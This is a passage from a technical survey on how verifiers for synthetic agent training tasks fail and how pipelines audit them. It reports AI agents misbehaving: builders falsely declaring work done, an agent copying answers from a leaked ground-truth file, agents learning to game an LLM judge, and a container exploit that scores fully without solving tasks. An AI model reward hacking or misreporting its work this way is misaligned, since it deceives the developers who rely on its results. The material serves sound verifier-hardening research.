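Such reports are unreliable even when they come from the agent that did the building. In *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 installed and configured 200 applications so that other agents could learn to operate them with a mouse and keyboard. The building agents often declared the job finished too early. Some left an application on its setup screen, used placeholder data where the task called for real data, or claimed to have done things they had never checked. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that the agents lost track of their remaining work after hundreds of thousands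 of tokens. A model that wrote tests from such a report could easily check for records that nobody had loaded.

To fix this, they required screenshots and logs from the running application, which a second agent compared with a checklist. For a terminal task, the equivalent is to build the container and let the model inspect it before writing the tests, as FACET does. The initial-state tests in Endless Terminals, by Gandhi and colleagues, help, but they come before the verifier, so they can't cover a helper file that only the verifier mentions.

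### Tests that are wrong about files that do exist

Most of the false negatives that Yao and colleagues describe involve no missing file. The tests find the agent's work and misjudge it.

In the simplest case, a test contains a wrong number. The tests for `task_009230` store 0.664815 where the formula gives 0.664799. The agent's other values all matched the tests, but this one wrong constant reduced its reward to 0.

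A model that writes tests for a problem it hasn't solved can store a wrong answer in them. That happened in the two verifiers that rejected the reference solution to the protein task. One, written with Gemini CLI, contained a guessed answer for each of the six sequences. The other, written with Qwen Code, calculated its answers with a rule fitted to 11 examples. The prompt from Zhang and colleagues had told the models not to invent a reference answer. According to its log, the Veritas agent planned to solve the problem and use the result as the ground truth, and dropped the plan only when it couldn't settle on an answer.

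The tests for `task_002319` rely on a wrong assumption about which frequency is strongest. The agent must convert a DNA sequence to numbers and apply a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the sequence repeats at each frequency. The instruction asks for the frequency index with the largest magnitude between 1 and N/2, where N is the length of the sequence. The agent found it at index 50,000, with a magnitude of about 1,311. The tests don't look for the maximum and instead require index N // 11, which is 10,000 for this sequence and has a magnitude of about 322.

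A sequence that repeats every 11 letters produces signals at its basic frequency and at multiples of it, and the signal at one of those multiples can be the strongest. The formula N // 11 gives only the index of the basic frequency, and the correct index here is exactly five times that. A test that computed the maximum from the data would have avoided the mistake.

Two other tasks have tests that look for specific text when they should check behavior. In `task_006064`, the agent repairs a Rust text-processing program that must keep only spaces and the letters a to z. The repaired program passed both tests of its output, but a third test requires the source code to contain `is_alphabetic`, the name of a Rust function. The agent had used `is_ascii_alphabetic`, which doesn't contain that string, so it earned 0.

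The agent's choice, `is_ascii_alphabetic`, was arguably better. It accepts only unaccented English letters, as the instruction requires, while Rust's `is_alphabetic` also accepts letters such as é. The agent could have passed the test without changing how the program runs, by adding a comment containing `is_alphabetic`.

In `task_001036`, the agent repairs a compromised data service, and part of the job is to make the web server Nginx listen on `127.0.0.1:8080`. The agent wrote the standard line for this:

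```nginx
listen 127.0.0.1:8080;
```

The test searches the configuration for the pattern `listen\s+8080\s*;`. This matches `listen 8080;` but not the line above, because the pattern doesn't allow an address before the port. The accepted version is also less secure, because it opens the port on all of the machine's network addresses, whereas 127.0.0.1 restricts the server to connections from the same machine. The test thus rejects a setting that follows the instruction and accepts one that violates it. A better test would send a request to the specified address and a second request to confirm that the server doesn't answer on other addresses.

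A test that sends real requests can still be wrong, as in `task_001040`. The workspace includes a small server that receives training logs as CSV files. It accepts a file only as part of a web form, in a field named `file`, and answers anything else with error 400. The agent must put Nginx in front of this server, write a program that rejects malformed logs, and start everything up. Three of the four tests passed. The fourth sends the CSV data as the bare request body, without a form, and requires the success code 200. The server returned 400, as it was written to do, and the agent received no reward.

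This last fault makes the test reject every solution that leaves the supplied server's behavior unchanged. When every attempt fails, an all-or-nothing reward produces no GRPO update. The Rust test rejects only some solutions, which can be worse for training. If half the agents in a group write `is_alphabetic` and the other half write `is_ascii_alphabetic`, only the first half pass, and the GRPO update makes the model more likely to use the less suitable function.

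### Which checks catch which defects

Five kinds of check could expose these faults before training: the container build, the no-op run, the oracle run, cross-reading, and a review of agents' failed attempts at the task. In cross-reading, a model reads the instruction, workspace files and tests together without running them, as in RIVER's audit.

| Defect | Build | No-op run | Oracle run | Cross-reading | Rollouts |
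|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dockerfile copies a file that doesn't exist | yes | not reached | not reached | yes | not reached |
| Tests need a file that the setup never creates (`000051`) | no | no | yes | yes | all fail |
| Tests look for a filename that the instruction doesn't give | no | no | only if the solution uses the instruction's name | yes | nearly all fail |
| Tests can't reach the evidence they need | no | no | yes, if it uses the same setup as training | only if the reader knows what the tests receive | all fail |
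| Wrong expected value (`009230`, `002319`) | no | no | only if the solution gets the right value | only if the reader works it out | correct answers fail |
| Tests match text instead of behavior (`006064`, `001036`) | no | no | only if the solution uses different text | yes | some or all fail |
| Request that the supplied server refuses (`001040`) | no | no | yes | only if the reader checks the server's code | all fail |

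The no-op run catches none of the defects in the table, since a test that rejects correct work usually fails on an untouched workspace too. The build catches only the first defect, so a collection validated by building alone, as TMax was, can contain all the others.

The oracle run is the most useful single check, but it needs a reference solution, which TMax's pipeline doesn't produce. It can also miss a mistake that the solution shares with the tests, which is why some rows are marked "only if".

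Cross-reading is the only one of the five that doesn't need a container, so a developer can apply it to a large collection. It works well for faults that are visible in the text, such as the Nginx pattern, and less well for faults that require a calculation. RIVER's two judges usually agreed that a task was defective but seldom agreed on why, so their labels are more useful for deciding which tasks to discard than for working out what to fix.

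When every rollout fails, comparing the failures can help distinguish a broken task from a hard one. If several agents report 0.664799 and the tests require 0.664815, the stored number is more likely to be wrong than the agents' answer, because wrong answers on a hard task would probably differ more. The identical error messages on SETA's archive task similarly suggested that the task was broken. Agreement is weaker evidence when all the attempts come from one model, which may repeat the same error.

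*ClawGym* (Bai, Song et al., 2026) uses several of these checks but has no oracle run for its training tasks. Its pipeline produced 13,500 tasks for personal assistants that work with local files, such as merging sales tables into a report. GPT-5 writes the instruction, the input files and the verifier. The pipeline runs each verifier on the starting files alone and rejects any that already gives a substantial score. GPT-5.4 then compares the verifier with the instruction and input files, looking for requirements the verifier misses and conditions the task doesn't justify, such as exact wording or extra fields. A separate review removes tasks that rely on tools or services that don't exist.

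These steps don't confirm that an agent can earn full marks. For the 200 tasks in their benchmark, Bai and colleagues confirmed this using either a successful attempt by a strong agent or a solution made by a person. For the training tasks, they asked people to rate a random sample of 50 on a scale from 1 to 5. The match between tasks and their files averaged 4.36, and the quality of the verifiers averaged 3.92. The lowest score, 3.50, was for whether an agent could carry out the task in the workspace provided. Bai and colleagues attribute this to assumptions about the workspace built into some tasks and to the number of steps they involve.

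## Tests that accept work that was not done

Weak verifiers were the most common defect in all three collections that Yao and colleagues audited for RIVER. The oracle run and the no-op run seldom expose them, because most wrong answers an agent might submit change the workspace without finishing the work.

### Answers that the agent can read

In TMax's `task_003722`, the agent must recover the text of a scrolling news ticker from a video. It has to extract one frame per second, crop the bottom of each frame, run text recognition, repair garbled characters and put the pieces in order. The test requires the result to have a similarity of at least 0.85 to the correct text, but that text is in the agent's workspace, at `/app/ground_truth.txt`.

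The agent came across this file but still tried to work from the video first. Its reconstruction had a similarity of only 0.368, so it replaced the reconstruction with the text from the file and received a reward of 1.

The comparison itself works, so running the verifier on more final states would not reveal the fault. Moving the file to a test folder like Harbor's, which is added to the container only after the agent stops, would fix it. The same change would fix `task_001515`, where the agent should recover a matrix from a voice recording but can read it in the reference program that the tests use. In `task_008903`, the instruction leaks the answer because its example of the output format shows the three correct lines. Using made-up values in the example would fix that.

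Some pipelines search for leaks before training. Reflection checks the agent's container for privileged information. When it makes a software task by removing a feature from a working codebase, it also scans the container image for remaining copies of the removed code and tests. This scan takes little compute, but it can miss an answer that appears in another form.

### A program that the verifier never runs

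In `task_008402`, the agent must fix a C++ program that finds the fastest route between two datacenters and writes it to a JSON file. The instruction requires the solution to be entirely in C++, with no separate Python or Bash program. The verifier checks that the C++ program exists and is executable and that the JSON file contains the right route, but it never runs the program.

The agent repaired and compiled the C++ code, but the program kept timing out without writing the JSON file. The agent then wrote a Python script that computed the route, and received full reward. The route was correct, so this is a false positive only because the instruction asked for a working C++ program. A better verifier would delete the JSON file, run the C++ program and check the new file. Running the program on a second network with a different fastest route would also catch one that prints a stored answer.

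### Changes that nobody asked for

An agent can do everything the instruction asks and still cause harm by changing something else. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tests whether the verifiers in two benchmarks detect such changes. AppWorld simulates everyday apps such as payment services, and WorkArena has agents fill in forms and order items in ServiceNow, a business platform. Abrich edited correct runs by hand to introduce unwanted changes, and confirmed each change by separately inspecting the stored data.

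One AppWorld task asks the agent to send a payment request to each coworker who hasn't paid for a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received two, and the run still passed. The tests compare the data before and after the run to check which tables changed and that old requests are intact, and they match new requests to the expected amounts by recipient. But they don't count the new requests, so they miss the duplicate, which has the same recipient as the original.

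Abrich repeated the last write in 48 AppWorld tasks from 16 templates, and 39 of the edited runs passed. In 33 of those, the app recorded no additional write, so there was no evidence of harm. The other six were confirmed false positives from two templates, the dinner task and one that adds songs to a queue. Adding one assertion per template to count the new records rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs.

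WorkArena's form verifier checks the fields that the task names and relies on a script in the web page to detect changes to any others. The script stores its record of those changes in the page, so the record is lost when submitting the form loads a new page. When Abrich called the verifier once, after submission, it accepted all 36 runs that had filled in an extra field. Calling it after every field caught many of these changes, but all eight runs that filled in an extra text or reference field last still passed. A modified verifier that kept the record outside the page fixed the problem.

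Both verifiers were good at checking the requested work. AppWorld's rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93, and in the other nine the omission was harmless because the default value was already correct. Abrich designed the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so the contrast partly reflects where Abrich looked, and the counts don't estimate how often agents make such changes. But agents do repeat writes, as in AppWorld's own baseline runs, where they sent the same payment request twice in 29 failed attempts.

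Counting records also catches only a narrow range of errors. Abrich ran the improved tests on 13 earlier agent runs that had passed the original tests, and all 13 passed again. In one of them, the agent had started playing music that nobody requested. A stricter verifier could reject every change that the task doesn't call for, but its author would then have to list all the harmless changes as exceptions, such as new timestamps.

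### Tasks in which nothing should change

Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. This happens because the benchmark determines success by replaying the reference solution to get the correct final database, then comparing that with the database the agent left.

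When the reference solution is to refuse a request and write nothing to the database, an agent that applies the policy and explains the refusal leaves the same database as one that never replies. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in 24 τ²-bench tasks, all about airlines.

The agent's messages would show the difference, and τ²-bench can check whether a message contains a required piece of text. That works for a price or a date but less well for a refusal, which an agent can phrase in many ways. The benchmark also has checks in which a language model judges the conversation, but none of the 146 tasks Zhang and colleagues examined counts them toward the reward.

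Requiring tests to fail whenever the agent does nothing would remove these tasks from a training set. Without a better check, it would also remove the situations in which an agent should decline to act.

### Near-misses

To find weak tests before training, a pipeline can run the verifier on results that are almost right. *Beyond Task Completion* uses this method for tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. Four different language models work in sequence. They write the instruction, the initial state, the verifier, and finally a set of finished states for testing the verifier. One of these states, $s^+$, should meet every requirement. The others, $s_1^-, \dots, s_K^-$, imitate realistic errors, mostly by changing a value, leaving out a step or completing a step only partially. If $s_0$ is the initial state and $e$ the verifier's score, the pipeline accepts the task only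 if

$$e(s_0) = 0, \qquad e(s^+) = 1, \qquad e(s_k^-) < 1 \ \text{ for every } k.$$

For the log task, the near-misses could be a report of 16, a report of 20 that also counts lower-case "error", and a report with 17 under the wrong key. The tests from the first section reject all three.

If any condition fails, the pipeline sends the evidence only to the model that wrote the verifier. After that model rewrites the verifier, the pipeline generates new near-misses and checks all three conditions again, repeating until the task passes or the repair budget runs out. Each round needs only a few model calls and $K+2$ runs of the verifier, and no agent has to attempt the task.

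The loop is built on the assumption that the verifier is at fault. It therefore pushes the verifier to accept a wrong answer if the supposedly successful state is wrong, and to reject correct work if a near-miss actually meets the instruction, although the next round may replace that near-miss. The method also tests only the errors that a model generates. A near-miss with a missing payment request would not have exposed AppWorld's duplicates, which only a state with an extra request could reveal.

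### Altered solutions in an audit of official verifiers

Zhang and colleagues used near-misses to audit the verifiers that come with existing benchmarks. In τ²-bench, the reference solution is a list of actions, so a program can produce the near-misses by deleting one action or moving one argument to a neighboring value. The program also makes two correct variants of each solution, for example by adding a read-only query. The 146 airline and banking tasks fell into three groups:

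- On 89 tasks, the verifier gave the right verdict on everything: it accepted the reference solution and both variants, and rejected the no-op run and every near-miss.
- On 33 tasks, it rejected the no-op run but accepted at least one near-miss. On average, it caught only 53% of the near-misses for these tasks.
- The other 24 are the tasks where nothing should change.

No verifier rejected a correct variant, but an additional query is a mild test of strictness because it leaves the database as it was.

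Terminal tasks have a solution script instead of a list of actions. Zhang and colleagues ran only the first three-quarters of each script, or removed its last line that does something. They also took the complete result and damaged one output file, for instance by multiplying a number by 1.1, deleting a record or reversing a comparison in a program. They then ran the official tests on each altered result and judged the accepted ones by hand:

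| | Terminal-Bench | TB-Science |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks tested | 33 | 39 |
| Altered results | 133 | 146 |
| Rejected by the tests | 89 | 100 |
| Accepted, and harmless | 34 | 41 |
| Accepted, but wrong | 10 | 5 |

Terminal-Bench's tests accepted 44 of 133 altered results, but most of those 44 were still correct. In 15 of them, the alteration had no real effect. A script often ends by printing a message or confirming that a file exists, so cutting those lines doesn't change the files it produces. Other alterations changed a file without breaking a requirement. In the TB-Science task about damage on a plate, changing `slope <= 0.0` to `slope < 0.0` left a program that still located the damage.

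Software testers call such alterations equivalent mutants, and counting them makes the tests look worse than they are. If all 89 rejected results were wrong, Terminal-Bench's tests accepted 10 of 99 wrong results, or about 10%, rather than a third. Zhang and colleagues had to judge 29 Terminal-Bench results and 28 TB-Science results individually to establish this. Their alterations also do not target the tests' particular weaknesses, and a truncated file is easier to reject than a plausible mistake.

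In three other benchmarks, they used alterations better suited to the verifier:

- DeepSWE has hand-written checks for coding tasks. Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from the correct patch, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one incomplete patch still got full marks. They count every such patch as wrong, although a removed block could sometimes be harmless too.
- MCP-Atlas uses one language model to score all its answers and allows numbers to be up to 5% off. The judge accepted values that were 6% off on 40 of 500 tasks and rejected values that were 4% off on 100. On 72 tasks, it changed its verdict when it saw the same input twice.
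- Agents' Last Exam has a separate program to score each task. A language model read the programs for 82 tasks and reported 723 suspected defects, of which 158 survived a second model's attempt to refute them. Zhang and colleagues tested 70 of these by running a counterexample and confirmed 36, which affected 27 tasks. Most of the other 34 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't earn full marks in their setup.

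One confirmed defect in Agents' Last Exam is in a task that requires assigning transactions to customers. The verifier compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction is assigned to, so it gives full marks even if every transaction goes to "unknown customer". A model's reading of the code isn't enough to establish a defect. The second model rejected 565 of the reported defects, 83% of them because the behavior was intended or the report exaggerated its severity.

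### Deliberate defects in the verifier

The test cases used to check a verifier can be too weak to detect its faults. A developer can measure this by breaking the verifier on purpose and seeing whether any case detects the fault. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) did this with the reward function of τ-bench. Its eight checks confirm, for example, that scoring a run leaves the database unchanged, that the reference solution passes, and that an agent that accomplishes nothing fails.

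Chen wrote 21 defective versions of the reward function. Some pass every run, some ignore the database, and some return a result that depends on the order in which runs are scored. Chen tried each version on three sets of tasks, which were τ-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and a small artificial set. In 57 of the 63 combinations, a separate comparison could distinguish the defective version from the original, and the checks caught 54 of those 57.

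The three misses came from one version, which hides its own errors. The check designed for this situation triggers an error and inspects what happens next. When no error appears, the check records the situation as not applicable instead of reporting a fault.

The checks also apply to a real defect that Chen had found earlier. τ-bench's reward function finds the correct final state by resetting the database and replaying the reference solution in it, but it did not restore the agent's version afterward. The benchmark's own runner is unaffected because it uses the first verdict and never reads the database again. Chen's software scored each run a second time, which compared the reference solution with itself, so an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

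Chen replayed all 4,320 recorded runs with correct scoring, and the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24.0 to 33.6 percentage points across the four agents, and the agent with the highest original score fell to third.

This kind of test makes no model calls, but it requires software that can reset the environment, read its state and replace the reward function. Chen could not apply it to a second, independently built benchmark. Chen invented the 57 defects, so the figure of 54 out of 57 doesn't predict how many unknown defects the checks would find. τ-bench uses one reward function for all its tasks, whereas each synthetic terminal task has its own tests and can have its own mistakes.

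### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find those it handles badly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers for math answers, tool calls and short Python programs. Each generated answer goes to two verifiers, one strict and one with planted bugs. An answer that only the buggy verifier accepts points to a check missing from that verifier.

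The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong math answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. Ray chose both the bugs and the inputs, so these rates mean little by themselves, and the effect of each repair is more informative. For tool calls, checking the tool's name reduced the false positives only from 437 to 374 out of 500, while checking the values passed to it as well reduced them to 187.

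Ray then tested existing software on 40 correct and 60 incorrect math answers. The library math-verify accepted 10 of the incorrect answers, all of which contained the right value but did not mark it as the final answer. Ray describes this as a mismatch with a stricter rule, which is fair because some developers would want to accept such answers.

A stricter checker, based on the algebra library SymPy, accepted none of the 60 wrong answers. Both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers, so the fall in accepted answers from 50 to 40 came entirely from removing the ten false positives. Ray presents this fall as a drawback of strictness. A stricter checker may well reject some correct answers, but showing this would require testing correct answers in more unusual formats.

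A test set for verifiers needs correct answers as well as wrong ones. The validator jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it couldn't parse any of them. Because the set contained no correct calls, a verifier that rejects everything would get the same perfect score.

Ray's experiments run on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. Fuzzing terminal tasks would take more computing resources, because each generated answer would be a whole workspace in its own container. Fuzzing also needs a trustworthy strict verifier for comparison, which a task written from scratch usually doesn't have.

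### A flaw that appeared during training

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of tasks on a simulated smartphone. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference list, ignoring actions that only read data. The remaining actions must use the same tools the same number of times as the reference, so a duplicate payment request would fail. The verifier compares details such as message identifiers exactly and uses a language model to check whether texts such as emails are equivalent. A drawback of this strictness is that an agent also fails if it sends the right message through a different messaging app.

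Froger and colleagues first tested the verifier by altering the reference actions. The verifier has to accept alterations that keep the solution valid and reject those that make it wrong. They describe these tests as quick to run but limited to behavior that somebody anticipated, and the altered solutions may not resemble what agents do.

When Froger and colleagues used the verifier as a reward for reinforcement learning, training exposed a flaw that these tests had missed. In tasks that ask for a fact, the verifier can compare only the final message to the user. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated code that contained no answer, and the language model judging the text accepted it. They added a general check on message style, and the problem did not return in their follow-up experiments.

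They also labeled 450 agent runs by hand. Of the runs that the verifier accepted, 99% were correct, and it accepted 95% of the correct ones. A language model given the same criteria and asked for a single overall verdict did much worse, with 53% of its accepted runs correct and 83% of the correct runs accepted. Hand-labeling tests the verifier on real behavior, but it takes a lot of human work. The 450 runs came from various models attempting the benchmark, so the 99% may not hold for a model trained for a long time against this verifier.

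### Agents that try to cheat

Reflection looks for such flaws before training begins. For Beam's terminal tasks, it gave an agent a list of known kinds of cheating and instructed it to earn full reward with an incorrect or incomplete solution. The agent could try several approaches on each task. Reflection removed every task where the agent succeeded.

This method can find faults that near-misses can't, such as a readable answer file, because the agent works in the real workspace rather than on a prepared final state. It takes far more compute, since an agent has to make full attempts at every task. Removing a task also discards an instruction and workspace that might have been usable with better tests.

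Reflection checked software tasks more systematically. Before seeing the hidden tests or the reference solution, a judge model lists the requirements it can establish from the instruction and the code. For each requirement, it then looks for a test that would fail if the requirement were violated. It also tries to write incomplete solutions that pass the tests. A passing incomplete solution counts against the task only if an agent could have discovered it without seeing the hidden tests.

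An agent can pass tests without doing the work if they run in a container that the agent or its patch can modify. Zhang and colleagues describe an exploit that used this weakness to score 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. Reflection's terminal tasks originally had the same weakness, and Reflection later moved the verifier to a separate container.

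A cheating agent may miss exploits that the model in training later learns to find. Reflection therefore kept examining rollouts during training and removed more tasks when it saw new ways of cheating. An agent told to avoid the work is also unlikely to find AppWorld's duplicate payment request, which comes from a run that completed all the work.

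## Keeping instruction, workspace, solution and tests in agreement

*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) uses the term *artifact drift* for when the instruction, workspace, reference solution and verifier describe slightly different versions of one task. In SETA's archive task, for example, the tests require JSON keys that the instruction never names. In TMax's `task_000051`, the tests need a program that the setup never creates. Each file looks reasonable by itself, and the fault appears only when someone compares it with the others.

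Rana and Ivanov call drift a construction problem, though it looks like a bug in the tests because they deliver the wrong reward. In the log task, the instruction specifies `report.json` but the tests check for `summary.json`. Changing either file would fix the task. The fault lies in a process that let two model calls choose the name separately. If authors write the parts independently, they can check agreement only afterward, and an audit that catches one mistake doesn't stop the process from producing more.

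The instruction, workspace, solution and tests must all agree with one another, which makes six pairs to check. An oracle run checks the three pairs among the workspace, solution and tests. It doesn't use the instruction, so the three pairs that include the instruction need another safeguard.

### Deriving all four parts from one specification

The most thorough remedy is to write each shared fact only once. Anchor does this for office work in business software, in five steps:

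1. A domain expert picks a kind of work, such as buying stock to fill customer orders, and describes the records, decisions, rules and goal involved.
2. An engineer turns the description into a constraint program. Its variables are the decisions (how many units to buy from each supplier), its constraints are the rules (every order arrives on time), and its objective is usually to spend as little as possible.
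3. The pipeline draws random parameters $\theta$, such as prices, deadlines and stock levels.
4. CP-SAT, a solver from Google's OR-Tools library, looks for a solution. Anchor either rejects the parameters or gets a solution $x^*_\theta$ that the solver has proved optimal.
5. Four generators turn the solved program into an instruction, the starting records, a script that carries out $x^*_\theta$, and a verifier.

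The generators are deterministic, so the same parameters always give the same task. Rana and Ivanov used the pipeline to build ERP-Bench, a set of 300 tasks in Odoo, an open-source program for managing a company's sales, purchases, stock and manufacturing. Ten practitioners spent about 40 hours in total on interviews and review, which produced 29 task patterns. After that, generating another task takes almost no extra work.

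In one of the easy tasks, four customers order 32 sound-absorbing panels, and the warehouse holds 27. The company can't make more, so the agent has to buy at least five. Two of the four suppliers deliver too late. The third delivers in three days but charges $380.63 for a panel that sells for $442.85. That leaves a margin of 14%, below the 28.7% the instruction requires. The fourth charges $278.72 but has a minimum order of 11 panels. The stored plan buys 11 from the fourth supplier and takes the other 21 from stock.

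The same figures appear throughout the task:

| Fact | Instruction | Workspace data | Reference solution | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels in stock | 27 | 27 | uses 21 | 27.0 |
| Minimum margin on new purchases | 28.7% | 28.7 | reaches 37.1% | 0.287 |
| First customer's budget | $1,922 | $1,921.97 | spends $1,771.40 | 1921.97 |

If someone changed the margin in the specification to 25%, the instruction, the workspace and the verifier would all change with it. The last row still shows a small case of drift, because the instruction rounds the budget up. An order for exactly $1,922 would obey the instruction but exceed the figure that the verifier receives. This causes no harm here, because four panels at the required list price cost $1,771.40.

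In a run of about 11 minutes, Anchor rejected 732 sets of parameters to get its 300 tasks, 275 in quick checks before the solver ran and 457 at the solver. Because it rejects them before creating any task files, every surviving task has a known solution, including those that agents rarely complete. Coding agents solved 70.5% of the easy tasks within five attempts but only 22.3% of the hard ones, so a filter based on sampled attempts would have discarded many of the hard tasks.

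In all 300 tasks, the stored solution earned full reward and an agent that did nothing earned zero. The first result is weaker evidence than it looks because the solution and the verifier come from the same program, so that run mainly tests the code that translates the program. Rana and Ivanov also didn't compare these tasks with similar ones whose parts were written separately, so the result doesn't measure how much drift the method prevents.

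In some tasks, a supplier cancels or a production line breaks down, and the agent must repair the plan with as few changes as possible. An untouched plan would score well on that measure because it has no changes, so Rana and Ivanov added a rule that gives a score of zero if the broken plan is still there. The instruction, workspace, solution and tests can all agree on what the task is while the scoring formula still rewards the wrong thing.

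They also looked for any rollout that satisfied every constraint and beat the proven optimum. Such a rollout would mean that the solver applies a rule that is missing from the verifier, or that the agent has found a way to fake the result. An agent could, for example, type a low price into a purchase order, so the verifier calculates spending from the suppliers' recorded offers. None of the 16,159 rollouts beat the optimum. This check can't detect a rule that is missing from both the solver and the verifier.

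That is also the main objection to the approach. Suppose the constraint program leaves out one of the company's purchasing rules. The instruction doesn't include the rule, the stored plan doesn't account for it and the verifier doesn't check it. Both basic runs still pass, and the four parts agree with one another. Rana and Ivanov grant this, but answer that a mistake in the specification needs only one correction, after which the generators rebuild every affected task.

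The answer is right about how much work it takes to fix a mistake, but it doesn't help anyone find one. An error in the specification is harder to notice than drift because it leaves no contradiction for a careful reader to spot. Finding it takes someone who knows the business, and about half of the practitioners' 40 hours went into reviewing generated tasks. A single error also affects more tasks, since each pattern supplies 8 to 12 and a mistake in the shared verifier code could affect all 300.

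The method suits only work that a constraint program can describe. Rana and Ivanov exclude negotiation, managerial judgment and anything whose result lies outside the business software. Most terminal tasks don't fit either, since nobody can write "find out why this server won't start" as a set of equations. A simpler form of the idea would still work for the log task:

```python
spec = {
    "log": "/home/user/app.log",
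    "report": "/home/user/report.json",
    "key": "error_count",
    "lines": 200,
    "errors": 17,
}
```

One function would write a log with 17 ERROR lines, and three others would insert the same values into the instruction, the solution script and the tests. The tests could then never look for `summary.json` when the instruction asks for a different file. The tasks would be less varied, because every task from this template would be about counting lines in a log.

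### Giving every check a public source

Pipelines that let a model write each part freely can't copy values from one place, but they can limit what the tests may demand. RST's rule of contract validity does this: the tests may enforce only what the instruction states or the agent can learn from the workspace. To apply the rule, Li and colleagues list every condition that can change the reward and sort the conditions into four groups:

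| Condition | Where the agent must be able to learn it | Example for the log task |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement with no other public source | the instruction | the key `error_count` |
| A requirement that a local file documents | that file, with a pointer to it in the instruction | a README that says which lines to exclude |
| A secondary output | the instruction names it, and a local file may describe its format | a file listing the matching lines |
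| A check that only rejects fakes | nowhere | rejecting an empty report |

Under this rule, the instruction for SETA's archive task would have to state the key names and status word or mention a sample report that contains them.

RST's prompts forbid putting everything in the instruction, although that would be simpler, on the grounds that long lists of paths, fields and steps lead agents to take shortcuts. They allow about three absolute paths and set a target of 80 to 130 words. The concern is plausible, since an agent given a complete list of checks can infer what it can afford to skip, but RST's experiments don't test it. The restriction also makes fairness depend on whether a requirement is "discoverable", which is a matter of judgment. An agent that never opens the README will fail a test that the pipeline treats as fair.

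RST automatically searches for files that neither the solution nor the workspace provides, which enforces part of the rule. The same check confirms that any evidence the agent is supposed to discover exists. It would reject `task_000051`. However, it would accept the log task if `solve.sh` and the tests both used `summary.json` while the instruction said `report.json`, because the solution creates `summary.json`. Catching that mistake requires reading the instruction, which RST leaves to a model.

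Li and colleagues audited how well instructions and tests match, but their main measure runs in the opposite direction from contract validity. Let $R$ be the requirements in the instruction, $D$ those that the agent can discover in the workspace, and $C$ those that the tests enforce. Then:

$$\text{contract validity: } C \subseteq R \cup D \qquad\qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|R \cap C|}{|R|}$$

Contract validity protects the agent from hidden requirements, while coverage measures the share of stated requirements that the tests check. In the log task, the instruction states four requirements: the file must be at a certain path, contain a JSON object, report the right number, and have only one key. The tests check the first three, so a report with an extra key would pass. Coverage is therefore 3 out of 4, or 0.75, even though the tests contain no hidden requirements.

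In RST's audit, median coverage rose from 0.42 in the first round to 0.57 in the fifteenth. The share of tasks with weak coverage fell from 32.8% to 1.2%, and the share with strong coverage rose from 14.3% to 38.0%. Li and colleagues conclude that scores on later tasks reflect the instruction more faithfully. That is a fair comparison between rounds, but a median of 0.57 is still modest. In a typical task from the last round, the audit found no matching check for 43% of what the instruction asks, so an agent might skip some of that work and still earn the full reward.

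The figure also doesn't measure hidden requirements, since adding an unfair test to a task leaves its coverage unchanged. Another measure in the audit, "hidden-check protection", rose from 38.2% to 63.5%. If it measures what its name suggests, more than a third of the tasks in the last round still lacked that protection. This would fit the later audit by Yang and colleagues, which rejected some RST tasks for hidden requirements.

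Other evidence from RST suggests that agreement declined over the rounds. When reviewers based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the best tasks from several rounds, the average score for agreement between instruction and tests fell from 4.94 out of 5 in the first round to 4.70 in the last, and the average for fairness of the tests fell from 4.65 to 4.45. The last-round averages cover only ten tasks, so the decline may be noise. Still, the claim that agreement improves over the rounds depends on the measure used.

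Longer tasks make the rule harder to satisfy. The median number of assertions in RST's tests grew from 17 to 57. If each assertion independently had a 1% chance of enforcing something the agent couldn't know, about 16% of tasks with 17 assertions would contain at least one hidden requirement, compared with 44% of tasks with 57. A pipeline that lengthens its tasks therefore needs a lower error rate per assertion to keep the same share of fair tasks.

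### Reading by a model that did not write the task

Running the reference solution against the tests doesn't check whether the instruction agrees with the workspace, solution or tests. A reviewer can check this by reading the instruction alongside them. Terminal-World's automatic checks don't involve the instruction, so they would pass a test for a file that the instruction doesn't mention. ClawGym's review compares the verifier with the instruction and looks for both missing checks and overly strict ones.

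In FACET, Shi and colleagues start cross-reading before any task files exist. Their pipeline first writes an outline of the solution and an outline of the instruction. A model then confirms that:

- both outlines assume the same starting state and the same goal;
- the steps of the solution support every requirement in the instruction;
- every required effect will be visible in the final state.

The last condition removes requirements that no verifier could check, such as a rule about using a method that leaves no trace. Correcting an outline also takes less work than rebuilding a container. But the check can't catch mismatches that arise later, for example when a repair to the workspace changes a port number. FACET addresses these by letting each later step inspect the running container.

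Anchor also uses a language model as a reviewer, even though its four parts share a source. The reviewer looks for rules in the instruction that the verifier never checks, stored plans that break a stated rule, and records that the solver relies on but the setup never creates. It also compares the task with Odoo's source code and documentation. All four parts could use the same wrong meaning of a database field, and only evidence from outside the task would reveal the error.

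A model from another company is a better reviewer of a task than the model that built it. The agent that built SETA's archive task already had the key `archived_successfully` in its context, from both the solution and the tests, which helps explain why self-review failed for Shen and colleagues. Starting a new conversation with the same model removes that text but leaves the model's habits unchanged.

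A developer could make the exercise stricter by withholding the tests at first. The reviewer would see the instruction and workspace, list the files, keys and values it would produce, and then compare its list with the tests. An agent that attempts the task does much the same thing, with the advantage that it must commit to every detail.

### What failed attempts reveal

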